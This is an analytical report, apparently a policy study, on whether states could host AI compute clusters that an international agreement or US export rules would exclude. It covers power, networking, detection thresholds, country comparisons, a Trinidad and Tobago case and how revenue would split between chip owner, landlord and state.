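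Training involves far more communication, but nearly all of it is between chips inside the data center. Only the training data and the finished model have to enter or leave it. Epoch AI describes a hypothetical 10 GW run that uses 2,000 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models train on. At an assumed 4 bytes per token, a 100-gigabit-per-second link could deliver them all in about a week. A remote host with one such link could therefore serve a very large training run. It could also run some finished models, since a customer whose AI agent works for an hour won't notice a delay of a tenth of a second.

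A host without 1 GW in any one place might split a run across several sites. In the simplest method, data parallelism, every site holds a copy of the model and processes its share of each batch of data. The sites then combine the changes they have calculated, update their copies and start on the next batch. Epoch AI calculated the delay this would cause for 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of fiber. Each batch would take about 5 seconds to process, and combining the results would take less than a quarter of a second, so a 100-day run would take at most five days longer.

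This speed requires 6 petabits per second between neighboring sites, about 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. On land, the whole network would cost about $410 million ($290 million for fiber and the rest for switches), compared with $150 billion for the racks it connects.

A 1 GW run needs less network capacity. If the model and its training data both shrink by the same factor, the same method gives roughly 0.9 petabits per second, or nearly five MAREA cables. So a country could combine several medium-sized power plants fairly cheaply, as could neighbors with a land border, but a group of distant islands would find it much harder. Ordinary internet connections are far too slow. Epoch AI thinks developers who pool scattered computers over the internet are unlikely to gather enough compute to match the largest companies this decade.

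### Staff and physical security

Bernstein estimates that the largest data centers need only 8 to 10 employees. That looks much too low for a site that runs around the clock. If 3 percent of 350,000 chips failed each year, technicians would have to handle 29 failures a day, in addition to any problems with pumps or transformers. A permanent staff in the low hundreds seems more likely to me, but even 300 people at $200,000 a year would cost less than 5 percent of the power bill.

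A state without local expertise can hire foreigners, but they may leave when conditions worsen. The UAE faces this risk. According to one estimate cited by Just Security, only around 15 percent of its AI workforce studied in the country, compared with more than half in Singapore and Saudi Arabia. The estimate covers AI workers generally and may not hold for the electricians and engineers who keep a data center running.

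Data centers in Bahrain and the UAE were among the first targets of Iran's drone and missile attacks on the Gulf in 2026, and Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline for more than four months by late July. Just Security assumes that war insurance costs 0.5 percent of capital spending a year, or about $235 million on $47 billion. Together with a six-month delay and somewhat higher building costs, that insurance would be enough to push returns in the UAE below those in the United States.

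Insurance pays for the building but can't restore the tenant's lost months of training. Only a government can provide air defense, and small states often depend on allies for it. This would be a particular problem for a haven, whose allies might belong to the agreement it was undermining. It also couldn't hide the site, since Epoch AI's researchers estimate the power of data centers by measuring their cooling equipment on satellite images.

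### How much smaller a forbidden cluster can be

These quantities are for a site that could compete with the largest AI companies, but an agreement may forbid much smaller sites. The table scales the figures down in proportion, although small sites cost somewhat more per megawatt. The training figures come from Epoch AI's 10 GW example, which assumes Blackwell chips running at 30 percent of their maximum speed.

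| Power | Chips | Capital | Electricity per year | Training in 100 days | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 3,000–4,300 | $0.5bn | 0.09 TWh | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 days |
| 100 MW | 30,000–43,000 | $4.7bn | 0.88 TWh | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 hours |
| 1 GW | 300,000–430,000 | $47bn | 8.76 TWh | 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 30 minutes |

The last column uses the limit of 10^24 FLOP from the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. A 10 MW site would exceed it in about two days. If an agreement instead prohibited only runs above 10^27 FLOP, a 1 GW site would need 20 days to exceed the limit, a 100 MW site 200 days and a 10 MW site five and a half years. The higher limit would leave far fewer possible hosts for a prohibited run.

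The middle row is roughly the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run known when Epoch AI made its calculation. A 100 MW host could have repeated that run in about three months, but it would soon fall well behind the largest sites. The record for power in a single data center has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. A site with a tenth of the record power would have less than a twentieth a year later if it did not expand.

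The US rule of November 2026 sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, which is lower than any row in the table. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to the total for one data center or several linked ones, so splitting the chips between connected buildings doesn't avoid it. The threshold equals about 758 H100s at 15,824 TPP each, close to the figure of about 750 that The Vanguard USA (2026) takes from TechCrunch. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole facility uses 2.44 times as much power as its AI chips, so 758 H100s would need up to about 1.3 MW. The multiplier comes from a newer type of server, so the conversion supports only a rough figure of 1 MW.

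Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, those chips would cost about $24 million and reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. AI hardware does roughly 40 percent more work per unit of energy each year, according to Epoch AI, so reaching a fixed TPP limit takes half as much power after about two years.

A state that cannot host a frontier cluster may therefore still be able to host a smaller, forbidden one, which may also be harder to detect. By the same conversion, the 10,000 H100s that Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate would draw about 17 MW, and the 1,000 they are unsure about would draw 1.7 MW. A 1 MW site uses as much electricity as about a thousand American homes. Almost any country could supply that, along with the water, fiber and staff, so the main physical obstacle at this size is getting the chips.

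## Which countries could host a gigawatt-scale cluster

A 1 GW site uses 8.76 TWh a year, or about 0.03 percent of the roughly 31,700 TWh of electricity the world generated in 2025. That is less than 0.1 percent of China's annual output, but several times the annual output of some countries.

### Where AI compute is now

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) was the first attempt to map AI compute by country. It recorded which Nvidia chips customers of six large cloud providers, three American and three Chinese, could rent in each cloud region (a group of data centers around one city) in October 2023. It called countries with chips suited to training models the "Compute North", those with older chips better suited to running finished models the "Compute South", and those with none "Compute Deserts".

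Only 39 countries and territories had a cloud region. In the paper's table, 17 of these offered the A100, released in 2020, or a newer chip, 13 offered only the V100, released in 2017, and nine had no AI chips. China had more regions with AI chips than the United States (27 against 22), but the United States had eight of the nine regions with H100s, the best chip at the time.

This census counted places rather than chips, and it left out private clusters and Google's own processors. More recent counts measure computing power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, estimates that in May 2025 the United States had almost three-quarters of the capacity of the world's advanced AI clusters, China had 14 percent and the European Union had less than 5 percent. That leaves a little over 6 percent for every other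 country, including all the candidate havens.

A country's position can change quickly. In October 2023 the United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions and no AI chips in any of them. It is now building Stargate UAE, a site for OpenAI whose first phase is 1.4 GW. Epoch AI's median estimate is that this phase will be finished by January 2028.

### Fifteen countries compared

The table lists countries by how much of their electricity a 1 GW site would take.

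| Country | Output (TWh a year) | Share for 1 GW | Spare or exportable power | Cloud regions in 2023 (with AI chips) | US chips | 1 GW possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 751 | 1% | Wind and solar that the lines can't carry | 5 (1) | Open | In about two years |
| Saudi Arabia | 455 | 2% | Fuel for new gas plants | 2 (1) | License; 35,000 approved | In about two years |
| Malaysia | 190 | 5% | Some reserve capacity | 1 (1) | Open; new limits in 2026 | In about two years |
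| UAE | 170 | 5% | Surplus outside summer | 3 (0) | License; 35,000 approved | In about two years |
| Norway | 155 | 6% | Net exports of 12–18 TWh | 1 (0) | Open | In about two years |
| Kazakhstan | 120 | 7% | None at peak times | 0 | License | With new plant |
| Qatar | 55 | 16% | Fuel for new gas plants | 2 (0) | License | With new plant |
| Laos | 50 | 18% | Large exports, mostly under contract | 0 | License | With new plant |
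| Paraguay | 40 | 22% | Exports of 15–20 TWh | 0 | Open | With new lines |
| Ethiopia | 30 | 29% | A new 5 GW dam | 0 | Unclear | With new plant and lines |
| Iceland | 20 | 44% | Very little | 0 | Open | No |
| Bhutan | 11–14 | 63–80% | Exports in summer, imports in winter | 0 | Open | No |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 8.8–9.9 | 89–100% | Too little for 450 MW | 0 | Open | No |
| Mauritius | 3.3 | 270% | None | 0 | Open | No |
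| Guyana | under 2.2 | over 390% | About 15 MW | 0 | Open | No |

The output figures vary in quality. Brazil's is for 2025, and Saudi Arabia's is its consumption in 2024. Those for Trinidad and Guyana are calculated from local statements about demand. The rest are rounded approximations for recent years and could be off by 10 percent or more, as could the export figures. Even the best international dataset, *Global Electricity Review 2026* (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026) from the research group Ember, has 2025 data for only 91 of the 215 countries it covers.

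Cloud regions are a rough and outdated measure of data-center capacity. In the chip column, "license" means the US rules of October 2023 required an export license for advanced AI chips, and "open" means they generally didn't. Later rules may be stricter.

The last column is a judgment, and two years is a tight schedule for any country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that even the UAE, the fastest of the ten countries they studied, takes about 22 months to go from project approval to running the first chips at a 100 MW site, and about another year to reach full capacity. A state in the top group could probably have part of a 1 GW site running within two years of approving it, and the rest later.

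The evidence is strongest for the UAE because construction there is well under way. Malaysia has a large data-center industry, but the International Energy Agency puts its wait for a grid connection at just under three years. It could host a gigawatt-scale cluster only if a tenant starts with on-site power or takes over a connection someone else has secured. Norway exports more electricity in a normal year than such a cluster would use, but it might have to spread the load across several sites. Brazil has a huge grid and sometimes switches off wind and solar farms in the northeast, but a large site there would still have to wait for a grid connection.

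The middle group has fuel or rivers but lacks either power stations or transmission lines. Paraguay comes closest to being a small state with power to sell. It owns half of Itaipú, one of the world's largest dams, and sells Brazil the power it doesn't use, so it could supply 1 GW by exporting less. But the surplus seems to be shrinking. Brazil's net electricity imports, most of which come from Paraguay, fell from 23 TWh in 2021 to about 12 TWh in 2025. Laos also exports much of its output, but it would have to break or buy out long-term contracts with its neighbors. Ethiopia's new dam could supply several gigawatts when the river is high, but the country would need a much stronger grid to deliver 1 GW steadily to one customer.

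### Small states with plenty of energy

A country can be rich in energy per person or fuel in the ground and still lack enough spare, year-round electricity for a large cluster. Iceland generates about four times as much electricity per person as Americans use, but it has fewer than 400,000 people, and aluminum smelters already take most of the power. A 1 GW site would need 44 percent of national output. Bhutan also generates more per person than Americans use, but its rivers run low in winter, when it has to import electricity from India.

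Guyana has become a major oil producer but has little generating capacity. Its main grid had only about 270 MW available in September 2026 against a peak demand of about 255 MW, according to HGP Nightly News' *MORE POWER, SAME BLACKOUT RISK?* A 300 MW gas plant should open by June 2027. Guyana Standard reported that the government has signed a memorandum with the American chip company Cerebras for a data center that could need 100 MW from the same gas project. At 100 MW, the data center would use about 39 percent of the grid's peak demand, and a 1 GW site would use almost four times that peak demand.

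Some states in the bottom group could still power a smaller cluster large enough to exceed a strict limit on training. A 100 MW site would take about 4 percent of Iceland's electricity, 6 to 8 percent of Bhutan's and 9 to 10 percent of Trinidad's.

### Carnegie's model of data-center returns

A state that could supply the power still has to offer a better deal than its competitors. To find out what makes a location attractive, Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model that calculates the value of a 100 MW data center with Nvidia GB200 chips in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States.

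For each country, the model adds up 12 years of revenue and subtracts the cost of equipment, construction, electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes. It discounts future money at 6 percent a year after inflation. It then adds a value for the site at the end of the 12 years, equal to eight times its average annual operating earnings. The model assumes that each chip earns $10 an hour at first and is busy 70 percent of the time, and that the owner replaces the chips every four years. The results average a case where the owner runs gas turbines on site until a grid connection is ready and a case where it waits for the grid.

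An American site comes out at roughly $10 billion. The next table shows how much of that value various changes would remove.

| Change to a 100 MW site in the United States | Value lost |
|---|---|
| Delay of 18 months | $877m |
| Delay of one year | $543m |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441m |
| Delay of six months | $353m |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338m |
| Delay of three months | $178m |
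| A 20 percent tariff on servers, with 60 percent passed on to the buyer | $172m |
| Extra cooling in a hot climate | $60m |

The delays don't scale evenly because the model discounts by whole years, so a delay can push a large chip purchase into the next year and reduce its calculated cost.

The UAE ranks first, 3.5 percent ahead of the United States, and Germany ranks last. The order follows construction time fairly closely, which is 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. A year's delay would drop the United States from second to fifth, and a prolonged war in the Gulf would drop the UAE to sixth. India has much cheaper construction and labor but ranks below the United States because it builds more slowly.

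Cheap construction doesn't help much because 70 to 80 percent of the capital goes on servers and other IT equipment, which costs about the same everywhere. Land is only about 1 percent, so empty land alone gives a state almost no advantage.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their results tentative. They have moderate to low confidence in the construction times outside the United States, and they often rely on a few projects per country. Of the fifteen countries in the table above, their model covers only the UAE. The report also has a political aim, urging democracies to build faster, but its figures don't obviously favor that case, since the UAE comes first.

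### How far the result depends on high rents

The cost of delay in this model comes mostly from the discount rate. If every payment arrives a year later, a 6 percent rate removes 5.7 percent of the value, or $566 million from $10 billion, close to the reported $543 million. The loss from delay therefore rises with the value of the site, while the loss from expensive electricity stays the same in dollars.

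This matters because the rent of $10 per chip-hour is high. It comes from on-demand prices for the GB200 in May 2026, while the Liquid Compute index for the B300 reached only $7.72 in October. The two chips aren't sold on the same terms, so the gap may partly reflect better service. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that a 5 percent change in revenue moves the site's value by about 8.5 percent. At that ratio, a rent of $7.72 would cut the value to around $6.1 billion. A year's delay would then cost about $330 million, which is less than the cost of doubling the electricity price. The delay and the doubled electricity price would cost the same at a rent of about $8.90 per chip-hour.

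The claim that time matters more than electricity therefore holds at high rents but weakens as rents fall, which is consistent with the report's own observation that power costs matter more when data centers earn less. However, the model doesn't seem to count what an AI developer gains by finishing its next AI system sooner, which could be worth more than the rent.

Speed matters more for excluded buyers. If they paid 33 percent more than the model's rent, the site would be worth over 50 percent more, and a year's delay would cost about $850 million. Their lenders would probably also charge more than 6 percent. At a discount rate of 15 percent, a year's delay reduces a site's value by 13 percent.

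### What cheap power is worth on its own

In the model, American power costs 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A state that charged half as much would save the owner about $220 million, enough to offset a delay of a little under four months. Free electricity would save $441 million and offset a delay of less than a year. Adding a tax break as large as the typical American one would bring the total to $779 million, still less than the cost of an 18-month delay, which is about how far Germany is behind the United States.

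Cheap power gives a state little advantage unless the power is available soon. Paraguay exports electricity from existing dams, and a tenant could use that electricity as soon as someone built the substation. Power from a dam or gas plant that is still being planned might take five years to arrive, and by then the tenant would have built elsewhere.

A government that offers a discount on spare, ready-to-use power is therefore probably charging too little. It could charge the American price or more and still attract tenants, as long as it connected them quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues similarly advise governments against subsidizing the industry. In their view, a government that can shorten the wait has a lot of freedom to set other terms, such as making the developer pay for grid upgrades.

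This reasoning applies to ordinary tenants, who can choose among many countries. An excluded buyer may have so few options that it accepts a slow host. Even then, the host would earn money from its willingness to break the rules, and cheap electricity would add little.

### Trinidad and Tobago

Trinidad and Tobago, a Caribbean state of 1.5 million people, wants data centers but isn't offering to host anyone the rules exclude. In July 2026 it signed memorandums with two American companies, and the prime minister's office said the US government had helped bring the parties together (Gibbs, 2026, *Trinidad and Tobago signs deals with U.S. companies for data centers*). The accounting firm Ernst & Young plans a 300 MW data center with partners, and Florida-based Hummingbird AI Holdings proposes one of 150 MW. The government expects more than 5,000 jobs, but that figure includes jobs from a plan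 to reopen a steel plant.

Trinidad and Tobago is attractive for its natural gas, which generates nearly all its electricity, and for its undersea cables to North and South America (GZERO Media, 2026). But the gas is running short. Finance minister Davendranath Tancoo told parliament in October that supply had fallen by 45 percent to 2.4 billion cubic feet a day and that the main industrial estate was almost a ghost town, according to CBC Barbados' *Trinidadian government plans to reopen oil refinery*. He was blaming the previous government, so he had a motive to make the situation sound bad, but two large foreign producers of ammonia and methanol have shut plants because they couldn't get gas at a price they could afford.

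Dax Driver, a former head of the country's energy industry association, thinks this undermines the plan. He estimates that the two sites would raise electricity consumption by 40 to 45 percent and would certainly need new power stations (Christopher, 2026, *Driver questions power supply for proposed data centres*). If Hummingbird later expanded to 500 MW, as it says it might, the increase would be 71 to 80 percent.

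Driver also objects to the price of the gas. He estimates that the state electricity company pays $1.90 per million British thermal units (Btu), while petrochemical plants pay over $6. If the two data centers ran on power from an efficient gas plant, which burns about 7 million Btu per megawatt-hour, they would need only about 3 percent of the country's gas. But the country would earn about $113 million a year less by selling that gas at the electricity company's price than by selling it to petrochemical plants.

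The Carnegie model suggests that this subsidy would be a poor bargain. Charging the full price for gas would raise the cost of electricity by about 2.9 cents per kilowatt-hour. By the model's figures, that increase would cost the owner of a 100 MW site about $170 million over the site's life, roughly as much as a three-month delay. Trinidad would do better to charge the full price and focus on connecting the sites on time.

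Trinidad's schedule looks difficult to meet. *Govt says AI Data Centre concerns will be addressed* (Trinidad and Tobago Guardian, 2026) gives early 2028 as the target for the first commercial operations, 18 to 20 months after the signing. That is faster than Carnegie's estimate for the UAE, and that estimate starts only once a project has its permits and a confirmed source of power, neither of which Trinidad's projects had in July.

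Many of the public's objections concern water. Most of the country gets tap water on a schedule, in some places only once a week, and most homes have storage tanks. If the two sites relied entirely on evaporation for cooling, they would use about 15,800 cubic meters a day, as much as 79,000 people using 200 liters each. Desalinating that much would cost about $11.5 million a year at $2 per cubic meter, which the companies could easily afford. The objection is therefore more political than technical, because people whose taps are dry will notice a new customer that always has water, wherever it comes from. The activist Wayne Kublalsingh told the Associated Press that the government was presenting something that "looks like development, but which is not development".

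The government replies that the memorandums are not approvals and that technical and environmental assessments will come before any construction. Ronald Roopnarine, an academic at the University of the West Indies, considers the projects technically feasible but says nobody can judge their impact without detailed studies. The Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *Will new data centres go the way of Sandals Tobago?* (2026) criticizes the government for announcing projects without any apparent cost-benefit analysis. The same newspaper's *About those AI data centres* (2026) argues that the plans are too preliminary to justify either the hopes or the fears.

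Trinidad may get more gas from two fields, one in Venezuelan waters and one that straddles its maritime border with Venezuela. It needs US licenses for both, and in November its energy minister was still trying to settle how to measure the shared gas before a license deadline, according to The Rio Times' *Trinidad Refinery Reopening Nears Cabinet* (2026). Trinidad could hardly host developers in defiance of the United States, since Washington could withhold both the chips and the fuel for the power stations.

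## How the money is divided between chip owner, landlord and state

Most of the revenue from a rented AI cluster goes to the owner of the chips, who has already paid much of it to the chipmakers. Suppose a 1 GW site holds 350,000 Blackwell chips and rents them all out year-round at $3 per chip-hour. That rate is close to what Datasection's client probably pays in Japan and well below the rents of late 2026. The site earns 350,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $3, or about $9.2 billion a year.

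| Part of the revenue | $bn a year | Share | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip depreciation | 3.8 | 41% | Nvidia, its suppliers and server makers |
| Interest and normal return on the chips | 0.8 | 8% | Lenders and investors |
| Building rent | 1.3 | 15% | Landlord |
| Operations | 1.2 | 13% | Staff, repair firms, network and software suppliers |
| Electricity | 0.7 | 8% | Power company |
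| Left over before tax | 1.4 | 15% | Chip owner |

All the amounts are calculated. The chips cost $19 billion at $54,400 each, the price Datasection paid. Megaspeed's purchases suggest a similar price. In July 2025 its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, recorded orders of $804 million for 249 GB300 modules and $136 million for extra components, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). That comes to about $52,400 per chip if each module is a rack of 72 chips.

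In a cost model by Epoch AI, the owner of an American site has to recover 24 percent of the price of its servers every year to pay them off with a normal return. For $19 billion of servers, that is $4.6 billion a year. The table splits this amount by assuming that the chips last five years. Electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average American price in the same model. The rent figure comes from a lease in Malaysia.

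The figure for operations is the least certain. The brokerage CGS International estimated from the accounts of CoreWeave, the American compute provider, that such a business keeps about 65 percent of its revenue after running costs, before interest, tax and depreciation (The Star's *YTL Power expected to gain from stronger AI earnings* (2025)). At that margin, running costs here total $3.2 billion, and the figure for operations is what remains after subtracting rent and electricity.

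The chip owner's $1.4 billion depends heavily on how much customers use the chips and how long the chips last. If customers used them only 70 percent of the time, the owner would lose about $1.4 billion a year. If the chips lasted three years instead of five, it would lose $1.2 billion. Newer chips also need a higher rent. A gigawatt of Vera Rubin chips at $3 an hour would earn about $6.7 billion, less than the $7.8 billion of annual depreciation implied by the Foxconn figures in Mujtaba. But each extra dollar of hourly rent adds $3.1 billion a year, and the chip owner receives nearly all of it because the other parties have fixed prices. A premium from an excluded buyer would therefore go to the chip owner unless the landlord and the state bargained for a share.

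### The YTL lease

The Megaspeed records that Reuters reviewed include a May 2025 agreement with YTL DC South, part of a Malaysian group that runs a large data-center park in Johor state. The Straits Times reports that the agreement is worth $897 million for 96 MW over seven years, with a $300 million bank guarantee. That is $1.33 million per MW per year, or $1.33 billion a year for 1 GW. Landlords usually charge only for the power available to the tenant's equipment, so if the 1 GW also had to cover the usual share for cooling and power losses, the rent would be closer to $1 billion. Reuters could not establish which of the recorded transactions went ahead.

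The price probably doesn't include electricity. Colocation landlords commonly pass that cost on to tenants. Keppel DC Reit, a Singapore property trust, passes on over 90 percent of it at its colocation sites in Singapore and Ireland, according to The Business Times' *Record electricity prices*. If the price did include electricity, at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the landlord would spend $0.73 million of each $1.33 million on it and keep $0.6 million, too little to recover the cost of construction. Building a megawatt of capacity in Malaysia costs about $7 million, according to JPMorgan figures reported in Gupta's *Malaysia’s data centre pipeline beats neighbours, but Singapore will keep premium status*. At the 13 percent a year that Epoch AI's model uses for buildings, the landlord needs $0.91 million a year to recover that.

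| Location | Rent per kilowatt per month | Rent per MW-year |
|---|---|---|
| YTL, Johor | $111 | $1.3m |
| Nakota, a planned campus | $130 | $1.6m |
| Sydney and Northern Virginia | under $165–238 | under $2.0m–2.9m |
| Singapore | $330–475 | $4.0m–5.7m |

The Singapore range comes from JPMorgan, which says these rents are more than double those in Sydney and Northern Virginia. The Nakota figure comes from a company announcement of a 15-year, $2.34 billion memorandum for 100 MW, reported in Blackridge Research's *Tachyon9 Secures 15-Year, $2.34 Billion MOU with Nidar Infrastructure*. This figure may cover more than the building.

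YTL's rent is the lowest of the four, so there is no sign that it charged Megaspeed a premium. The comparison is rough because a tenant that takes 96 MW for seven years should get a better price than one that rents a few racks, and because building in Singapore costs $12 million per megawatt. Another large lease in Johor would be the best comparison, but landlords usually keep those terms private. Construction costs suggest that any premium was probably well below a third. If the $1.33 million rent included a premium of a third, the ordinary rent would be $1 million, which would leave less than $0.1 million per megawatt for staff, upkeep and insurance after the landlord had recovered its building costs.

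YTL had little reason to ask for one. In May 2025, before the US blacklisting, Megaspeed was a lawful tenant that other landlords could also serve. YTL denies that its data centers helped divert chips to Chinese customers and says its business is colocation, not computing services. *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*, an article on the Malaysian technology site Lowyat.NET, relays the Times's different account of the business. According to two people familiar with the arrangement, Alibaba would commit to becoming a customer of a company like Megaspeed, which would use that commitment to raise money for chips and then find a landlord. Even if this account is right, YTL sold Megaspeed the same thing it sold everyone else, while Megaspeed supplied access to the chips, which were scarce.

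The guarantee, equal to about 28 months of rent, reflects the landlord's caution. Any landlord might ask a young company for security, but this tenant also turned out to carry a political risk. After the blacklisting, Malaysia's investment agency prepared to advise data centers not to host, lease space to or serve Megaspeed or Speedmatrix (Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*). A landlord in Johor could probably find another tenant within 28 months, since only 0.7 percent of colocation space there was vacant in July 2026, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Johor leads Asia-Pacific data centre pipeline* (2026).

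### A formula for the state's take

The state's annual take is

*M + T + F + W − H − S − G*

where *M* is the margin on electricity at the normal tariff, *T* is tax on profits made locally, *F* is fees and land rent, and *W* is the wages of local staff. *H* is the tax given up through tax holidays, *S* is the cost of selling power below the normal tariff, and *G* is grid spending that the state doesn't recover from the tenant. The wages go to households, so a finance ministry would count only the tax on them. They are small enough that this hardly matters.

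| $m a year for 1 GW | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin on electricity | 0 | 88 | 263 |
| Tax on local profit at 25 percent | 100 | 188 | 450 |
| Fees and land rent | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Local wages | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| Tax holidays | −100 | −75 | 0 |
| Subsidized power | −175 | 0 | 0 |
| Grid spending | −65 | −26 | 0 |
| **State's take** | **−229** | **207** | **843** |
| Share of the site's revenue | −2% | 2% | 9% |

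The inputs are assumptions, except where a source is named. All three cases assume a private landlord with a taxable profit of $400 million.

- In the low case, the chip owner books its whole profit abroad and the landlord pays no tax. The state sells power 2 cents per kilowatt-hour below cost and spends $500 million on the grid, spread over the years at 13 percent.
- In the middle case, a quarter of the chip owner's profit is taxable locally. Both companies pay a special rate of 15 percent, the state earns 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, and it spends $200 million on the grid.
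- In the high case, the state taxes all the profit at the full rate, earns 3 cents per kilowatt-hour and makes the tenant pay for the grid.

The biggest difference between the middle and high cases is where the chip owner reports its profit. A company with subsidiaries in two countries can influence this through the prices those subsidiaries charge each other. Megaspeed's records include about $300 million of cloud-service agreements between its Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries. Nothing suggests these were improper, but contracts like these determine which country can tax the profit. If rents rose by $1 per chip-hour, a 25 percent tax on the extra profit would raise about $770 million a year, but only if that profit were reported in the host country.

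Tax incentives can cancel the tax even when the profit is local. Malaysia offers new data-center companies either a special tax rate of 10 or 15 percent or an allowance worth 60 or 100 percent of their capital spending, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) by AMRO, a research body that monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea. A landlord that spent $7 billion and could set the 100 percent allowance against all of its $400 million annual profit would pay no tax for 17 years. A chip owner with the same allowance on $19 billion of chips would scrap the chips long before it owed any tax.

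AMRO's estimate is more favorable because it measures income for the whole country. It estimates that about 70 percent of a data center's operating expenses become domestic value added, mostly through rent and utilities. For the $3.2 billion of running costs above, that would be over $2 billion a year, about ten times what the state receives in the middle case. But this figure counts the full price of the electricity and the building, including resources the country could have used for something else. The money is also income for the country only if the landlord and the power company are local.

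AMRO's other estimate, that 30 percent of the value of capital spending stays in the country, looks too high for an AI site. The building accounts for $7 billion of the $26 billion here, or 27 percent, and much of its power and cooling equipment is imported too. The chips' share may be even larger. Epoch AI estimates that one of the operator DayOne's campuses in Johor, with 473 MW of IT power, cost $17.9 billion. At $7 million per megawatt, its buildings would account for only 18 percent of that.

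### Permanent jobs

Most data centers create only 30 to 50 permanent jobs, according to AMRO, so the number of jobs per megawatt depends on the size of the site. In 2024 Johor had 12 data centers averaging 33 MW each, which gives 0.9 to 1.5 jobs per MW. A 100 MW data center with the same staff would have 0.3 to 0.5 jobs per MW, so a gigawatt spread over ten of them would provide 300 to 500 jobs. The middle case assumes 400 jobs paying $30,000 a year each.

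Construction employs many more people, but only for a few years. Outside firms do regular maintenance and repairs, which AMRO counts as indirect jobs. Even if these jobs doubled total wages in the middle case, they would add only $12 million. Some of the permanent jobs may go to foreigners, since AMRO reports that Malaysia is short of graduates with the right skills and loses many of them to Singapore.

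### Gas and hydropower the state could export

If a state could sell its electricity to a neighbor, its margin on selling to a data center is only what the data center pays above the export price, after transmission costs. A government that owns a dam may pay almost nothing to run it and count the whole tariff as profit, even when it is losing money compared with exporting. For 1 GW, each cent of difference per kilowatt-hour comes to $88 million a year. A state that charges a data center 4 cents when it could have exported the power at 6 cents gives up $175 million a year, the same as the subsidy in the low case.

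The same applies to gas. At the prices Driver estimates for Trinidad and Tobago, supplying 1 GW with gas at the electricity company's price would cost the country about $250 million a year in lost sales to petrochemical plants, which is more than the state's entire take in the middle case.

Energy with no other buyer has no opportunity cost. Brazil, for example, would lose nothing by using the wind power its lines can't carry. A state should therefore sell power it can't export before power it can, though a data center that runs all year needs more than occasional surpluses. Power that has no buyer today may also be worth a lot once a neighbor finishes a transmission line, and a long contract at a fixed price would give that gain to the tenant.

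In 2025 Malaysia's data centers drew 850 MW of the 1,550 MW approved for them, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia data centre boom enters ‘reset mode’ as resource, funding realities bite*. Operators that use less than 85 percent of the power they declare now face a penalty of RM8.50 ($2.07) per kilowatt a month. The penalty on a full gigawatt would be only $25 million a year, so a company that expects scarce power to become more valuable might still keep reserving power it doesn't use.

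### How ownership changes the result

A government can own part of the business instead of only taxing it. The next table shows what it would earn in each role, before any tax, if the site's rent per chip-hour changed and other costs stayed the same.

| The state's role | Investment | At $2 | At $3 | At $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells power at a 1 cent margin | None beyond the power supply | $0.09bn | $0.09bn | $0.09bn |
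| Owns the building | $7bn | $0.4bn | $0.4bn | $0.4bn |
| Owns the chips | $19bn | −$1.7bn | $1.4bn | $7.5bn |

These are profits after a normal return on the investment. The figure for the building is the rent left over before deducting staff, upkeep and insurance. At $2 an hour the chip owner would lose money but still cover rent and electricity, so it would probably keep running the chips it had already bought. The power company and landlord are therefore fairly safe from a fall in chip rental prices, unless the tenant goes bankrupt or leaves.

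A state whose sovereign fund owns the chips benefits from a shortage like the one in 2026 but bears the risk that the chips become obsolete. If a much better chip cut the old ones' useful life to three years, the fund would lose about $1.2 billion a year at a rent of $3. The building could still house the next generation of chips, though it might need new cooling and power equipment. An energy-rich state with a large fund may accept that risk, but a small state without one would have to borrow several times its annual budget to buy the chips.

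Analysts' estimates suggest that the chip owner earns far more per megawatt than the landlord, though most of the difference pays for the chips. CGS International estimates that a company like CoreWeave earns $10 million per megawatt before interest, tax and depreciation. RHB Research uses a figure of RM1.4 billion, or about $340 million, for YTL's data-center arm, according to The Star's *YTL Power’s DC listing expected to unlock value* (2026). That is $1.1 million per megawatt if it refers to the 298 MW under contract, and $0.6 million if it refers to the 578 MW that RHB expects by the end of the 2028 financial year.

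In some arrangements, the customer takes the risk. Speedmatrix recorded the purchase of 2,248 H200 servers for $547 million, and Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary, had a $445 million agreement for 2,248 computing modules. Because the quantities match, these were probably the same machines. If so, Apex had committed to pay about 81 percent of their purchase price, and Megaspeed had much less to lose than a chip owner without such a customer.

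### A fee for asking no questions

Besides earning what any host would earn, a haven could charge for not asking who uses the chips. The most it could charge is the premium the chip owner collects from excluded buyers, less the owner's extra costs, such as more expensive loans. The price changes in Asia in November 2026 give a low estimate of 8 percent for that premium. At $3 an hour, an 8 percent premium is worth about $740 million a year for 1 GW, and a 33 percent premium is worth $3 billion. Even the lower figure is more than three times the state's ordinary take in the middle case, so a haven that could collect most of the premium would have a strong reason to want excluded buyers.

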